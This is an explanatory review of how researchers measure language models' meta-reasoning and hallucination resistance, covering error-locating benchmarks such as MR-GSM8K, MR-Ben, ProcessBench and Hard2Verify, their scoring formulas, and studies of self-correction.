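# Measuring meta-reasoning and hallucination resistance in language models

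## What the two abilities are and what a score must separate

Developers usually rate large language models by accuracy, the share of test questions they answer correctly. Accuracy does not measure two abilities that matter to anyone who relies on the answers. Meta-reasoning is reasoning about a piece of reasoning, such as judging whether a solution is right and where it first goes wrong. Hallucination resistance is the tendency to avoid plausible falsehoods by answering correctly, correcting oneself or abstaining. Researchers have built tests for both, drawing heavily on the psychology of how people monitor their own thinking. Measuring these abilities is difficult because a model can imitate a careful reasoner from memory.

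A school arithmetic problem shows what accuracy doesn't measure. A teacher buys 7 packs of 12 pens and gives 3 pens to each of 23 pupils. How many pens are left? The answer is 15. Four models might respond as follows.

| Type of response | What the model writes | Accuracy mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct derivation | 7 × 12 = 84 pens. 23 × 3 = 69 given away. 84 − 69 = 15. | 1 |
| Recalled answer, invented steps | 7 × 12 = 84 pens. 84 − 23 = 61. At 3 pens each, 15 are left. | 1 |
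| Confident wrong answer | 7 × 12 = 84 pens. 23 × 3 = 66. The answer is certainly 18. | 0 |
| Abstention | I am not sure of the answer, so I will not give one. | 0 |

Accuracy gives 1 to both the derivation and the recalled answer, although only the derivation would carry over to 8 packs, where the answer is 27. It gives 0 to both the confident 18 and the abstention, although only the 18 would mislead the teacher. On a test of 100 questions, a model that derives 50 answers and abstains on the rest scores 50%, the same as a model that recalls 50 answers and makes up the other 50. Because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, the second model would not raise its accuracy by abstaining instead of making answers up.

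Abstention means declining to answer. Memorisation means that a model reproduces an answer or a solution pattern from its training data without having a procedure that works on changed problems. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or answers. The last two often occur together, but a model may learn nothing usable from a leaked question, and it can memorise a pattern from similar exercises even if the test itself never leaked.

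Metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, is a broader term than meta-reasoning because it includes confidence and the decision to abstain. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no consensus on what the term means. Some researchers apply it to any loop in which a model reviews and revises its output, and others to a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The review also covers tests in which a model marks a solution as right or wrong, finds the faulty step and explains the fault. When someone else wrote the solution, such a test measures meta-reasoning but reveals little about whether the model can judge its own work.

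### Solving and supervising

Many of these tests draw on a two-level account of metacognition from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which supervises the object-level and holds a model of it. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates the meta-level's model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an action.

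Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. Reading, connecting the material with prior knowledge and filling gaps by inference all happen at the object level. Noticing that they have not learned a chapter would be monitoring, and going back to it would be control. In the pen problem, the multiplying and subtracting belong to the object level. Suspecting that 23 × 3 is not 66 is monitoring. Recomputing the product or withholding the answer is control.

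Monitoring and control can each fail without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A model that writes "this step looks doubtful" and then states its answer anyway is similar. Monitoring can also be inaccurate. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which college students had unlimited time to study each item and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items.

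In a language model, the two levels are functions and need not correspond to separate parts. The same network generates both the solution and the remark that the solution looks doubtful. A behavioural test therefore has to infer monitoring and control from the model's outputs, such as stated confidence, corrections and refusals to answer.

### False facts and invalid steps

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as true, that is false or unsupported. This term also has no settled definition. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, count any unqualified statement that a human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Including incoherent statements means that bad reasoning can count as hallucination. One of their examples is a model's solution to a statistics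 exam question that looped without reaching a conclusion. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort hallucinations by whether they conflict with the prompt, the rest of the response, or the facts.

It helps to distinguish factual hallucination from invalid reasoning, because a response can contain one without the other. Suppose the teacher had bought a gross of pens, which is 144, so that 75 were left. A model that writes "a gross is 120, and 120 − 69 = 51" reasons validly from a false fact. The recalled response in the table has the opposite fault. Its arithmetic is correct and its final statement is true, but subtracting pupils from pens makes no sense, and 15 does not follow from 61.

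A score that compares final answers with a reference catches the 51 but accepts the recalled 15. A score that checks only whether each step follows from the previous one catches the invented steps but can miss the false gross. Some hallucinations, such as fabricated citations, contain no reasoning steps to check. Norman and colleagues mention lawyers whom a court disciplined in 2025 for citing invented case law in their filings. The error 23 × 3 = 66, however, is both a false statement and a bad step, so a test containing only arithmetic can make the two kinds of error look the same.

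### Where the answer and the visible reasoning come from

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. For a question x and a response made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is a product:

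P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to make text like its training data more probable. The model learns both to derive answers and to recall them through this one procedure, and the training objective has no term that distinguishes the two.

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer, either because the prompt asks for it (chain-of-thought prompting) or because developers trained the model to produce it. Bilal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that chain-of-thought prompting helps considerably on mathematical and logical tasks and hardly at all elsewhere. It helps in mathematics because once the model has written down intermediate results, such as 84 and 69, later tokens can depend on them.

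Later tokens can depend on the trace, but they do not have to. The probability of "15" depends on the question as well as on the steps. If "15" has probability 0.97 after sound steps and 0.95 after nonsense, the model will almost always print 15 in both cases, and the steps will have almost no effect on the answer, however convincing they look. Mismatches between the thinking and the answer do occur in practice, and Liu and colleagues list them among the failures that characterise hallucinations. Visible self-checking does not resolve the problem either. Their review connects reflective passages in reasoning models with higher accuracy, but it also cites work in which such models reflected badly and entrenched their own errors with high confidence.

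Psychologists faced the same problem with people's reports on their own minds. Nelson and Narens compared introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through it, while a student of optics examines the telescope itself to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts. Nelson and Narens proposed to examine introspective reports as the student of optics examines the telescope, treating them as data to explain. We should treat a model's reasoning trace, or its stated confidence of 90%, the same way.

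Memorisation and reasoning are also matters of degree, and one answer can involve both. Someone who works out the pen problem still recalls 7 × 12 = 84 from the multiplication table. A model might do the same, or it might recall the template "total minus amount given away" and fill in new numbers, or recall the entire solution including the 15. Each of these leaves less to work out than the one before, and no sharp line divides them. A tester can measure how well a model's accuracy holds up as problems become less like anything in its training data.

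### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind named metacognition among the abilities that existing tests cover worst. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they proposed measuring how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing the systems with the range of human cognitive abilities. They divided cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Their account of metacognition keeps Nelson and Narens's monitoring and control and adds self-knowledge, such as knowing one's own limitations. Monitoring includes confidence calibration, noticing errors, judging one's progress in learning, and judging where a piece of information came from. A model with that last ability could report whether it worked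 out the 15 in the pen problem or remembered it.

In the framework's three stages, testers give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and see where the system falls in the distribution of human scores. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private, because a system that has already seen the solutions gives little evidence of general intelligence. They find "large coverage gaps" in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and note that many of the good existing tests are fully public and so open to contamination. They also warn that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. One model could well give all four responses in the table on four successive runs.

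Burnell and colleagues classify abilities by what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how it does so. This is in tension with their statement that "automatic pattern matching" would not typically count as reasoning, which is a claim about how a system works. Pattern matching and reasoning produce the same result on a familiar problem. Only unfamiliar problems can separate them, so the framework depends heavily on its requirement for held-out tasks.

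The framework came with a competition to fill the gaps, announced in Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026). It offered $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Submissions ran from March 17 to April 16. One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), describes the premise as a complaint that general benchmarks conflate recall with reasoning. Another entrant, who won a prize for executive functions, had started with metacognition but came to doubt the obvious method of asking a model how sure it is (*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*). Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate might not influence what the model does next, so the entrant considered having models bet on their answers instead.

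Google DeepMind followed this in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. Requiring repeated correct answers makes it harder for a model to pass by luck, but it does not separate recall from reasoning, because a model can repeat a memorised answer every time.

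### Three rival explanations

A high score on a test of meta-reasoning or hallucination resistance is good evidence of that ability only if recall, general ability at the task, and a fixed habit of caution do not explain the score.

A model can appear to judge a solution by recalling its training data, just as easily as it can appear to calculate an answer that way. If the training data contained a flawed solution and a comment on the flaw, the model can point to the faulty step without checking the solution.

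General ability is harder to remove from a score. A model that can solve the pen problem can grade other people's solutions by looking for 15 at the end. A model that is right 95% of the time can state 95% confidence on every question and look well calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The problem persists in *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026), which tested 35 models on 130 problems, most of them without a single correct answer. Each model answered alone, revised its answer after a self-review, and revised again after reading the views of eight other AI systems. The main conclusion is that larger models get better at evaluating reasoning but not at control, meaning the ability to adjust their strategy and resist unjustified pressure.

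Their own leaderboard gives this weak support. From GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.4, the evaluation score rises from 46.3 to 67.5, and the control score by nearly as much, from 62.1 to 82.3. Across all the models, one common factor accounts for 80% of the variation in the four ability scores. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the scores for separate metacognitive abilities largely reflected general competence, or general fluency in writing about one's reasoning.

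A fixed habit of caution can look like self-knowledge too. In a check on five models, Abtahi and colleagues found that a three-question checklist raised the share of revised claims from 37% to 96%. A model that revises nearly everything when told to look again is hardly distinguishing its weak claims from its strong ones. Liu and colleagues describe measures from psychology that separate the quality of confidence judgements from both skill at the task and a general tendency to be confident. To see why this matters, suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it abstains on 60 at random, it will on average give 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Its errors have dropped from 50 to 20, which looks like resistance to hallucination, but it is still wrong half the time when it answers. Suppose a second model with the same knowledge also abstains on 60 questions,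 but chooses 45 that it would have got wrong and only 15 that it would have got right. It gives 35 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it is right 87.5% of the time when it answers.

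## Scoring how well a model grades another's solution

A test that marks only final answers gives full credit to the recalled 15 with its invented steps. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model grade solutions, a change the paper describes as moving the model from the role of student to that of teacher. The model receives a question with a step-by-step solution that another model wrote, and judges whether the solution is right. If it judges the solution wrong, it identifies the first step with an error and explains the error.

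Suppose the solution to the pen problem reads:

1. 7 × 12 = 84 pens.
2. 23 × 3 = 66 pens given away.
3. 84 − 66 = 18 pens left.

A model earns full marks by answering that the solution is wrong, that the first error is in step 2, and that 23 × 3 is 69. The subtraction in step 3 is correct but uses the wrong number from step 2. The recalled response does worse here than under accuracy because human annotators read the working behind every right answer. Its final answer is right, but they would mark the working wrong where it subtracts 23 pupils from 84 pens.

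### The two benchmarks

MR-GSM8K contains 2,999 solutions to questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. MetaMath-7B, a small mathematics model, wrote all the solutions, with its output made random enough that about half (1,571) were wrong. Two people labelled each solution, and a supervisor settled their disagreements.

Only 1,418 of the solutions answer ordinary GSM8K questions. Another 222 answer questions that ask for a program, so the model has to find the faulty line of code. The remaining 1,359 answer backward questions, which hide one of the inputs and supply the answer. In the backward version of the pen problem, a teacher would buy X packs of 12 pens, give 3 pens to each of 23 pupils and have 15 left, and the task would be to find X. A solution has to set up 12X − 69 = 15 and arrive at 7. Remembering the original answer, 15, doesn't help because the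 question already contains it. Zeng and colleagues also argue that having the model grade solutions instead of writing them protects the whole test against contamination, but that claim needs separate evidence.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method beyond arithmetic. The benchmark has 5,975 annotated solutions in logic (1,441), biology (1,035), mathematics (918), chemistry (848), medicine (828), physics (667) and coding (238). The questions come from existing tests and range from high-school to professional level. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium wrote the solutions in early 2024.

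Annotators worked in three stages. They first judged whether the solution was correct. A wrong final answer automatically made it incorrect, but if the final answer was right, they checked all the working. They then marked the first step where a mistaken condition, assumption or calculation made the correct result unreachable. Finally, they explained the error and wrote a correction. Only 40.3% of all solutions and 16.2% of mathematics solutions were correct, so a model that rejected every mathematics solution without reading it would give the correct verdict about 84% of the time.

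### The MR-Score

Because blind rejection can look so accurate, both benchmarks score the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts track the truth. Let TP be the number of right solutions that the model accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

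An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is correct, 0 that the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 that every verdict is the wrong way round. The other two parts are plain proportions:

Step accuracy = wrong solutions whose first error step the model names / all wrong solutions

Reason accuracy = wrong solutions whose first error step the model names and correctly explains / all wrong solutions

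The MR-Score adds the three together, counting a negative MCC as 0:

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × step accuracy + w₃ × reason accuracy

Explanations need a separate score because a model can identify the faulty step but give a bad reason. An earlier version of *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A host invites 16 guests, a quarter of whom will not come, and so needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest. The program in the solution computes 16 × 0.75 and then adds the no-show fraction, 1/4, to the number of bags. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly identified that step as the error, but said the program should have subtracted the fraction from the number of guests, which is another mistake of the same kind.

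The weights are 0.2 for MCC, 0.3 for step accuracy and 0.5 for reason accuracy. They reproduce GPT-4-Turbo's reported score of 50.5 from its three published parts (0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3). Zeng and colleagues tried combinations in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that spread the models furthest apart. For MR-Ben, several combinations did this about equally well, so they picked one that favoured the harder tasks. This is a reasonable way to build a leaderboard, but it does not establish that an explanation is worth two and a half times as much as a verdict.

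Suppose a model grades 60 wrong and 40 right solutions. It rejects 45 of the wrong ones and accepts 30 of the right ones. It locates the first error in 24 of the wrong solutions and explains 15 of those errors correctly.

- MCC = (30 × 45 − 15 × 10) / √(45 × 40 × 60 × 55) = 1,200 / 2,437 ≈ 0.49
- Step accuracy = 24 / 60 = 0.40
- Reason accuracy = 15 / 60 = 0.25
- MR-Score = 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.34

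The model's verdicts are correct 75% of the time, but its MR-Score is 0.34. Comparing an MR-Score with ordinary accuracy is therefore misleading. Zeng and colleagues make this comparison when they report that models decline sharply from GSM8K to MR-GSM8K, but part of that decline comes from the change of scale.

A model could lose all ability to recognise a right solution and keep nearly its whole MR-Score. If it rejected all 100 solutions, its verdicts would be 60% accurate. TP and FP would both be 0, so the MCC formula would give 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. If the model did nothing except reject, its MR-Score would also be 0. But step and reason accuracy count only the wrong solutions, so rejecting right ones doesn't lower either measure. Suppose the model in the example rejected everything but still located and explained errors at its old rate, 24 and 15 for every 45 wrong solutions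 rejected. It would locate 32 errors and explain 20, for a score of 0.3 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.33. This estimate is a little high, since the errors it used to miss are probably harder to locate.

### The original rankings

Something close to this happened in the MR-GSM8K results. The table gives percentages for some of the models, tested without examples in the prompt.

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | MCC × 100 | Step accuracy | Reason accuracy | MR-Score × 100 |
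|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.3 | 96.8 | 86.6 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.3 | 95.6 | 89.0 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 51.3 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 11.3 | 98.5 | 20.4 | 32.9 | 18.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7 | 57.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 20.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 | 98.3 | 5.1 | 29.1 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
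| MetaMath-70B | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo led the earlier version of the study. OpenAI's o1 models, which appeared in September 2024 and reason at length before they answer, then scored about 20 points higher, but these rankings are now out of date.

Phi-3 scored well with only 3.8 billion parameters, which Zeng and colleagues took as a sign that good training data can make up for size. The table suggests instead that it scored well because it rejected nearly everything, including 89% of the right solutions. Phi-3 located the error in about a third of the wrong solutions that it rejected (32.9 out of 98.5), and so did Qwen1.5-72B, which is some twenty times larger (19.1 out of 57.1). Phi-3's step accuracy is higher only because it rejected more. If the three parts of the score had equal weights, Qwen would have scored higher, at 24.9 to Phi-3's 23.8.

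The zero for MetaMath-70B also needs careful interpretation, because the model mostly gave no usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues found that several specialised mathematics models reverted to solving the question instead of marking the solution. A very low MR-Score can therefore mean that a model did not follow the instructions, in which case the score is little evidence of whether it could have found the error.

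Examples in the prompt also changed the models' verdicts. When the prompt included three graded solutions, two of them correct, Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99% of correct solutions, up from 70%, but rejected only 8% of wrong ones, down from 52%. Most other models also became more lenient, though the o1 models did not. A model that judged each solution on its merits would not change its standard because of the mix of examples in the prompt.

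On MR-Ben, o1-preview again came first, averaging 58.9, ahead of o1-mini (51.0), GPT-4o (45.8) and GPT-4-Turbo (43.2). The advantage of the o1 series varied by subject. In mathematics, o1-mini scored 68.5 against GPT-4-Turbo's 44.3, but in logic it trailed 30.7 to 34.1.

A further experiment in *MR-Ben* separates noticing an error from locating it. Zeng and colleagues told some of the models in advance that the solutions were wrong. Llama3-70B's rate of locating the first error rose from 14.5% to 34.6%, while GPT-4-Turbo's barely changed, from 40.9% to 41.6%. This suggests that Llama3-70B could often locate an error once told that one existed, and that most of GPT-4-Turbo's remaining failures were in finding the right step.

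### ProcessBench and its successors

Later benchmarks mostly drop the explanation and keep the error location. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, written by twelve open models. The model under test gives the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if it finds no fault. Zheng and colleagues then compute two accuracies. One, a, is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names the exact step. The other, b, is the share of sound solutions it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

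F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The model in the worked example has a = 0.40 and b = 0.75, so its F1 is about 0.52. If it rejected everything, b would be 0 and so would its F1, however well it located errors. ProcessBench has the better formula in this respect. It also doesn't require anyone to grade explanations, but this means it cannot detect when a model names the right step by luck.

Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K questions and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems. A correct final answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems, at least for the models that wrote these solutions.

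In December 2024, o1-mini led ProcessBench with an average F1 of 87.9, against 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and 61.9 for GPT-4o. Process reward models, which are trained to rate each step of a solution, mostly did worse, partly because of their training labels. Math-Shepherd learned to rate a step by how often it led to a correct final answer, so bad steps that happened to lead to a correct answer could count as good ones. It scored 31.5, while a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 56.5.

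ProcessBench was still in use in 2026, when *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that a checker trained on machine-made labels again scored very low on it. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats rejecting a wrong solution at the wrong step as a separate kind of mistake. In the worked example, 21 of the 45 justified rejections are mistakes of this kind, but a score based only on verdicts would count those 21 as successes.

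High scores on ProcessBench did not carry over to harder material. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent competition problems, most of which had no short final answer to check. They kept 200 solutions, and specialists spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step failed if it relied on a claim left unjustified in the solution.

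GPT-5 was best at locating the first error, with an F1 of 69.7. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker models accepted almost every step, which is the opposite of how Phi-3 failed.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Pandit and colleagues tried asking models for a verdict on every step, then worked out the first error from those verdicts. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. A ten-point gap between two models may therefore depend on the prompt.

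Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, moved the task from written solutions to the work of AI agents. In their benchmark, TRAVERSE, a model has to find the first mistake in a run where an agent repairs software or operates a computer over dozens of steps. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are not a current limit.

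The same study suggests that the skill depends on training as well as general ability. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on labelled agent runs, and it located mistakes better than all six. It also worked on scientific tasks, which its training had not included. When Scout chose among an agent's several attempts at the same task, the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

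### Giving the model the answer

To grade a solution, a model normally has to solve the problem itself, so a low score may show only that it couldn't. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tried to avoid this by giving models a reference solution. They tested six models on VtG, a set of 1,002 wrong solutions to GSM8K questions, and on 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for each step.

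In a third condition, the model first used the reference to correct the student's own solution with as few changes as possible, then looked for the error using the corrected version. The pen problem shows why this might help. Suppose a student works in packs and reasons that each pupil gets a quarter of a pack, so 23 pupils get 5.5 packs, leaving 1.5 packs, or 18 pens. The reference solution's intermediate results, 84 and 69, don't appear in the student's work. A corrected version would give the pupils 5.75 packs, leaving 1.25 packs, or 15 pens, so it differs from the student's solution at the first calculated number.

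The table gives the percentage of first errors that each model located.

| Model | VtG: no help | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no help | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
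| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The reference helped Llama3-70B modestly, and the corrected version helped it much more, but this pattern didn't hold for every model. On the easier set, GPT-4o gained nine points from the reference alone and only one more from the corrected version. LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, gained nothing more from the corrected version on that set. The more solid finding is that the best models missed over a third of first errors in grade-school problems even when given the full answer.

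Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse on VtG with each kind of help. Although it could solve the same problems correctly by itself, its "corrected" solutions often kept the student's first error and added false steps later to reach the right final answer.

The same study found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's attempt at it. This suggests that locating errors takes more than problem-solving ability, but the evidence is not decisive, because these models solve nearly all GSM8K questions and so leave little variation to correlate. In Hard2Verify, by contrast, the ranking of models as graders roughly matched their ranking at solving very hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that grading requires some solving ability. These findings are compatible, since a model may need a certain level of mathematics to grade at all and still grade badly above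 that level.

### Who marks the explanations

Half of the MR-Score depends on whether an explanation is right, which is usually judged by another language model. MR-GSM8K used GPT-4-Turbo, which worked from the human explanation. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with experts on 82% of 1,668 explanations, but most of its errors were too lenient. It passed 218 of the 626 explanations that experts judged bad and failed 82 of the 1,042 they judged good.

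Zeng and colleagues reply that this hardly changes the final scores. GPT-4 scored 0.495 with human marking and 0.512 with automatic marking. A Llama 2 model they had trained on the task scored 0.105 and 0.118. The increases are small, but proportionally larger for the weaker model. Automatic marking raised the number of accepted explanations by 8% for GPT-4 and by 40% for the Llama model, from 99 to 139.

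In MR-Ben the marker agreed with an author's judgement on 92 of 100 explanations, including all 21 in biology but only 10 of 13 in mathematics. When three models marked the same 138 explanations of coding errors, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 83, Qwen2-72B 99 and DeepSeek-Coder 100. GPT-4-Turbo was also tested on both benchmarks, so it marked its own explanations. The MR-Ben paper warns that models tend to favour their own text.

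### Which error comes first

Exact-match scoring relies on every wrong solution having one identifiable first error. For example, a solution to the pen problem might begin "Step 1: To find what is left, take the 23 pupils from the pens" and continue "Step 2: 84 − 23 = 61". One reader will blame the plan in step 1 and another the subtraction in step 2. If the annotators had chosen step 1, a model that chose step 2 would get no credit.

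Experts often disagree when they mark solutions. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed only 48% of the time, even with a reference solution to consult. Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than real marking.

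Mistakes are also hard to label in agent runs. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it takes the run away from any path that could still solve the task, so annotators have to guess what the agent could recover from. Yet agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. Even so, two annotators agreed well on where the first mistake was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain why the best models found fewer than a third of these mistakes.

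Scoring every step makes a grader's score depend less on a single location. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this on Hard2Verify with precision, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, and recall, the share of wrong steps that the model flags. A model that starts flagging one step late then loses a little credit instead of all of it. But scoring every step requires deciding whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is itself wrong. Hard2Verify counts it as wrong. Zheng and colleagues considered the question too debatable to label, so ProcessBench stops at the first error.

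### Mistakes that are easy to spot

The solutions in MR-GSM8K all come from one small model, and those in MR-Ben come from three models from early 2024. Pandit and colleagues class all of these models as weak, and their own data suggest that errors are easier to find in a weaker model's solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded solutions by all three models to problems from the same pool. All three found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, with only 4 of 72 solutions fully correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions.

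This comparison is better evidence than the steep fall in scores from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify also has harder problems, mostly without final answers, and a stricter standard of proof, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of stronger models writing the solutions. Still, o1-preview's 70.7 on MR-GSM8K measures how well it found a 7-billion-parameter model's errors in grade-school arithmetic. The score is weak evidence of how well o1-preview would find an error in a solution by a model as capable as itself.

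## Scoring how well a model checks and repairs its own work

A model that can find an error in someone else's solution may still leave the same error in its own. Self-correction has four stages that can succeed or fail separately: noticing an error, locating it, correcting it, and leaving correct work alone. In the pen problem, a model that has written 23 × 3 = 66 might fail to notice that its answer of 18 is wrong, notice but place the error in the subtraction, or find the wrong product but recompute it as 68. A model that had correctly reached 15 might also change its answer to 18.

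In Nelson and Narens's terms, noticing and locating errors count as monitoring, correcting them is control, and leaving correct work alone takes both. A test that only compares accuracy before and after a review doesn't measure the four stages separately.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and then review their answers.

| Before review | After review | Model A | Model B |
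|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right (repaired) | 18 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong (spoiled) | 12 | 0 |
| Right | Right (unchanged) | 48 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong (unchanged, or a new wrong answer) | 22 | 34 |
| **Right after review** | | **66** | **66** |

Both models gain six points, but Model A spoiled 12 correct answers along the way. It repaired 45% of its wrong answers and spoiled 20% of its right ones, while Model B repaired 15% and spoiled none. If a is the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then:

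Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

For Model A, the change in accuracy is 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.06. The same review procedure can harm a more accurate model, because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 95%, the change would be 0.05 × 0.45 − 0.95 × 0.20 = −0.1675, a loss of almost 17 points. To break even, that model would have to repair wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

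### The 2023 finding

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The models received no outside information about whether they were right, and their accuracy fell in almost every test.

| Model and test | First answer (%) | After one review (%) | After two reviews (%) |
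|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

When asked to reconsider its answers, GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on GSM8K, but it changed about a quarter of them and made more correct answers wrong than it fixed. Its score fell much further on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them.

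Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model reconsidered only wrong answers, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one, which means s was zero and accuracy could not fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% with the answer key and fell to 38.1% without it.

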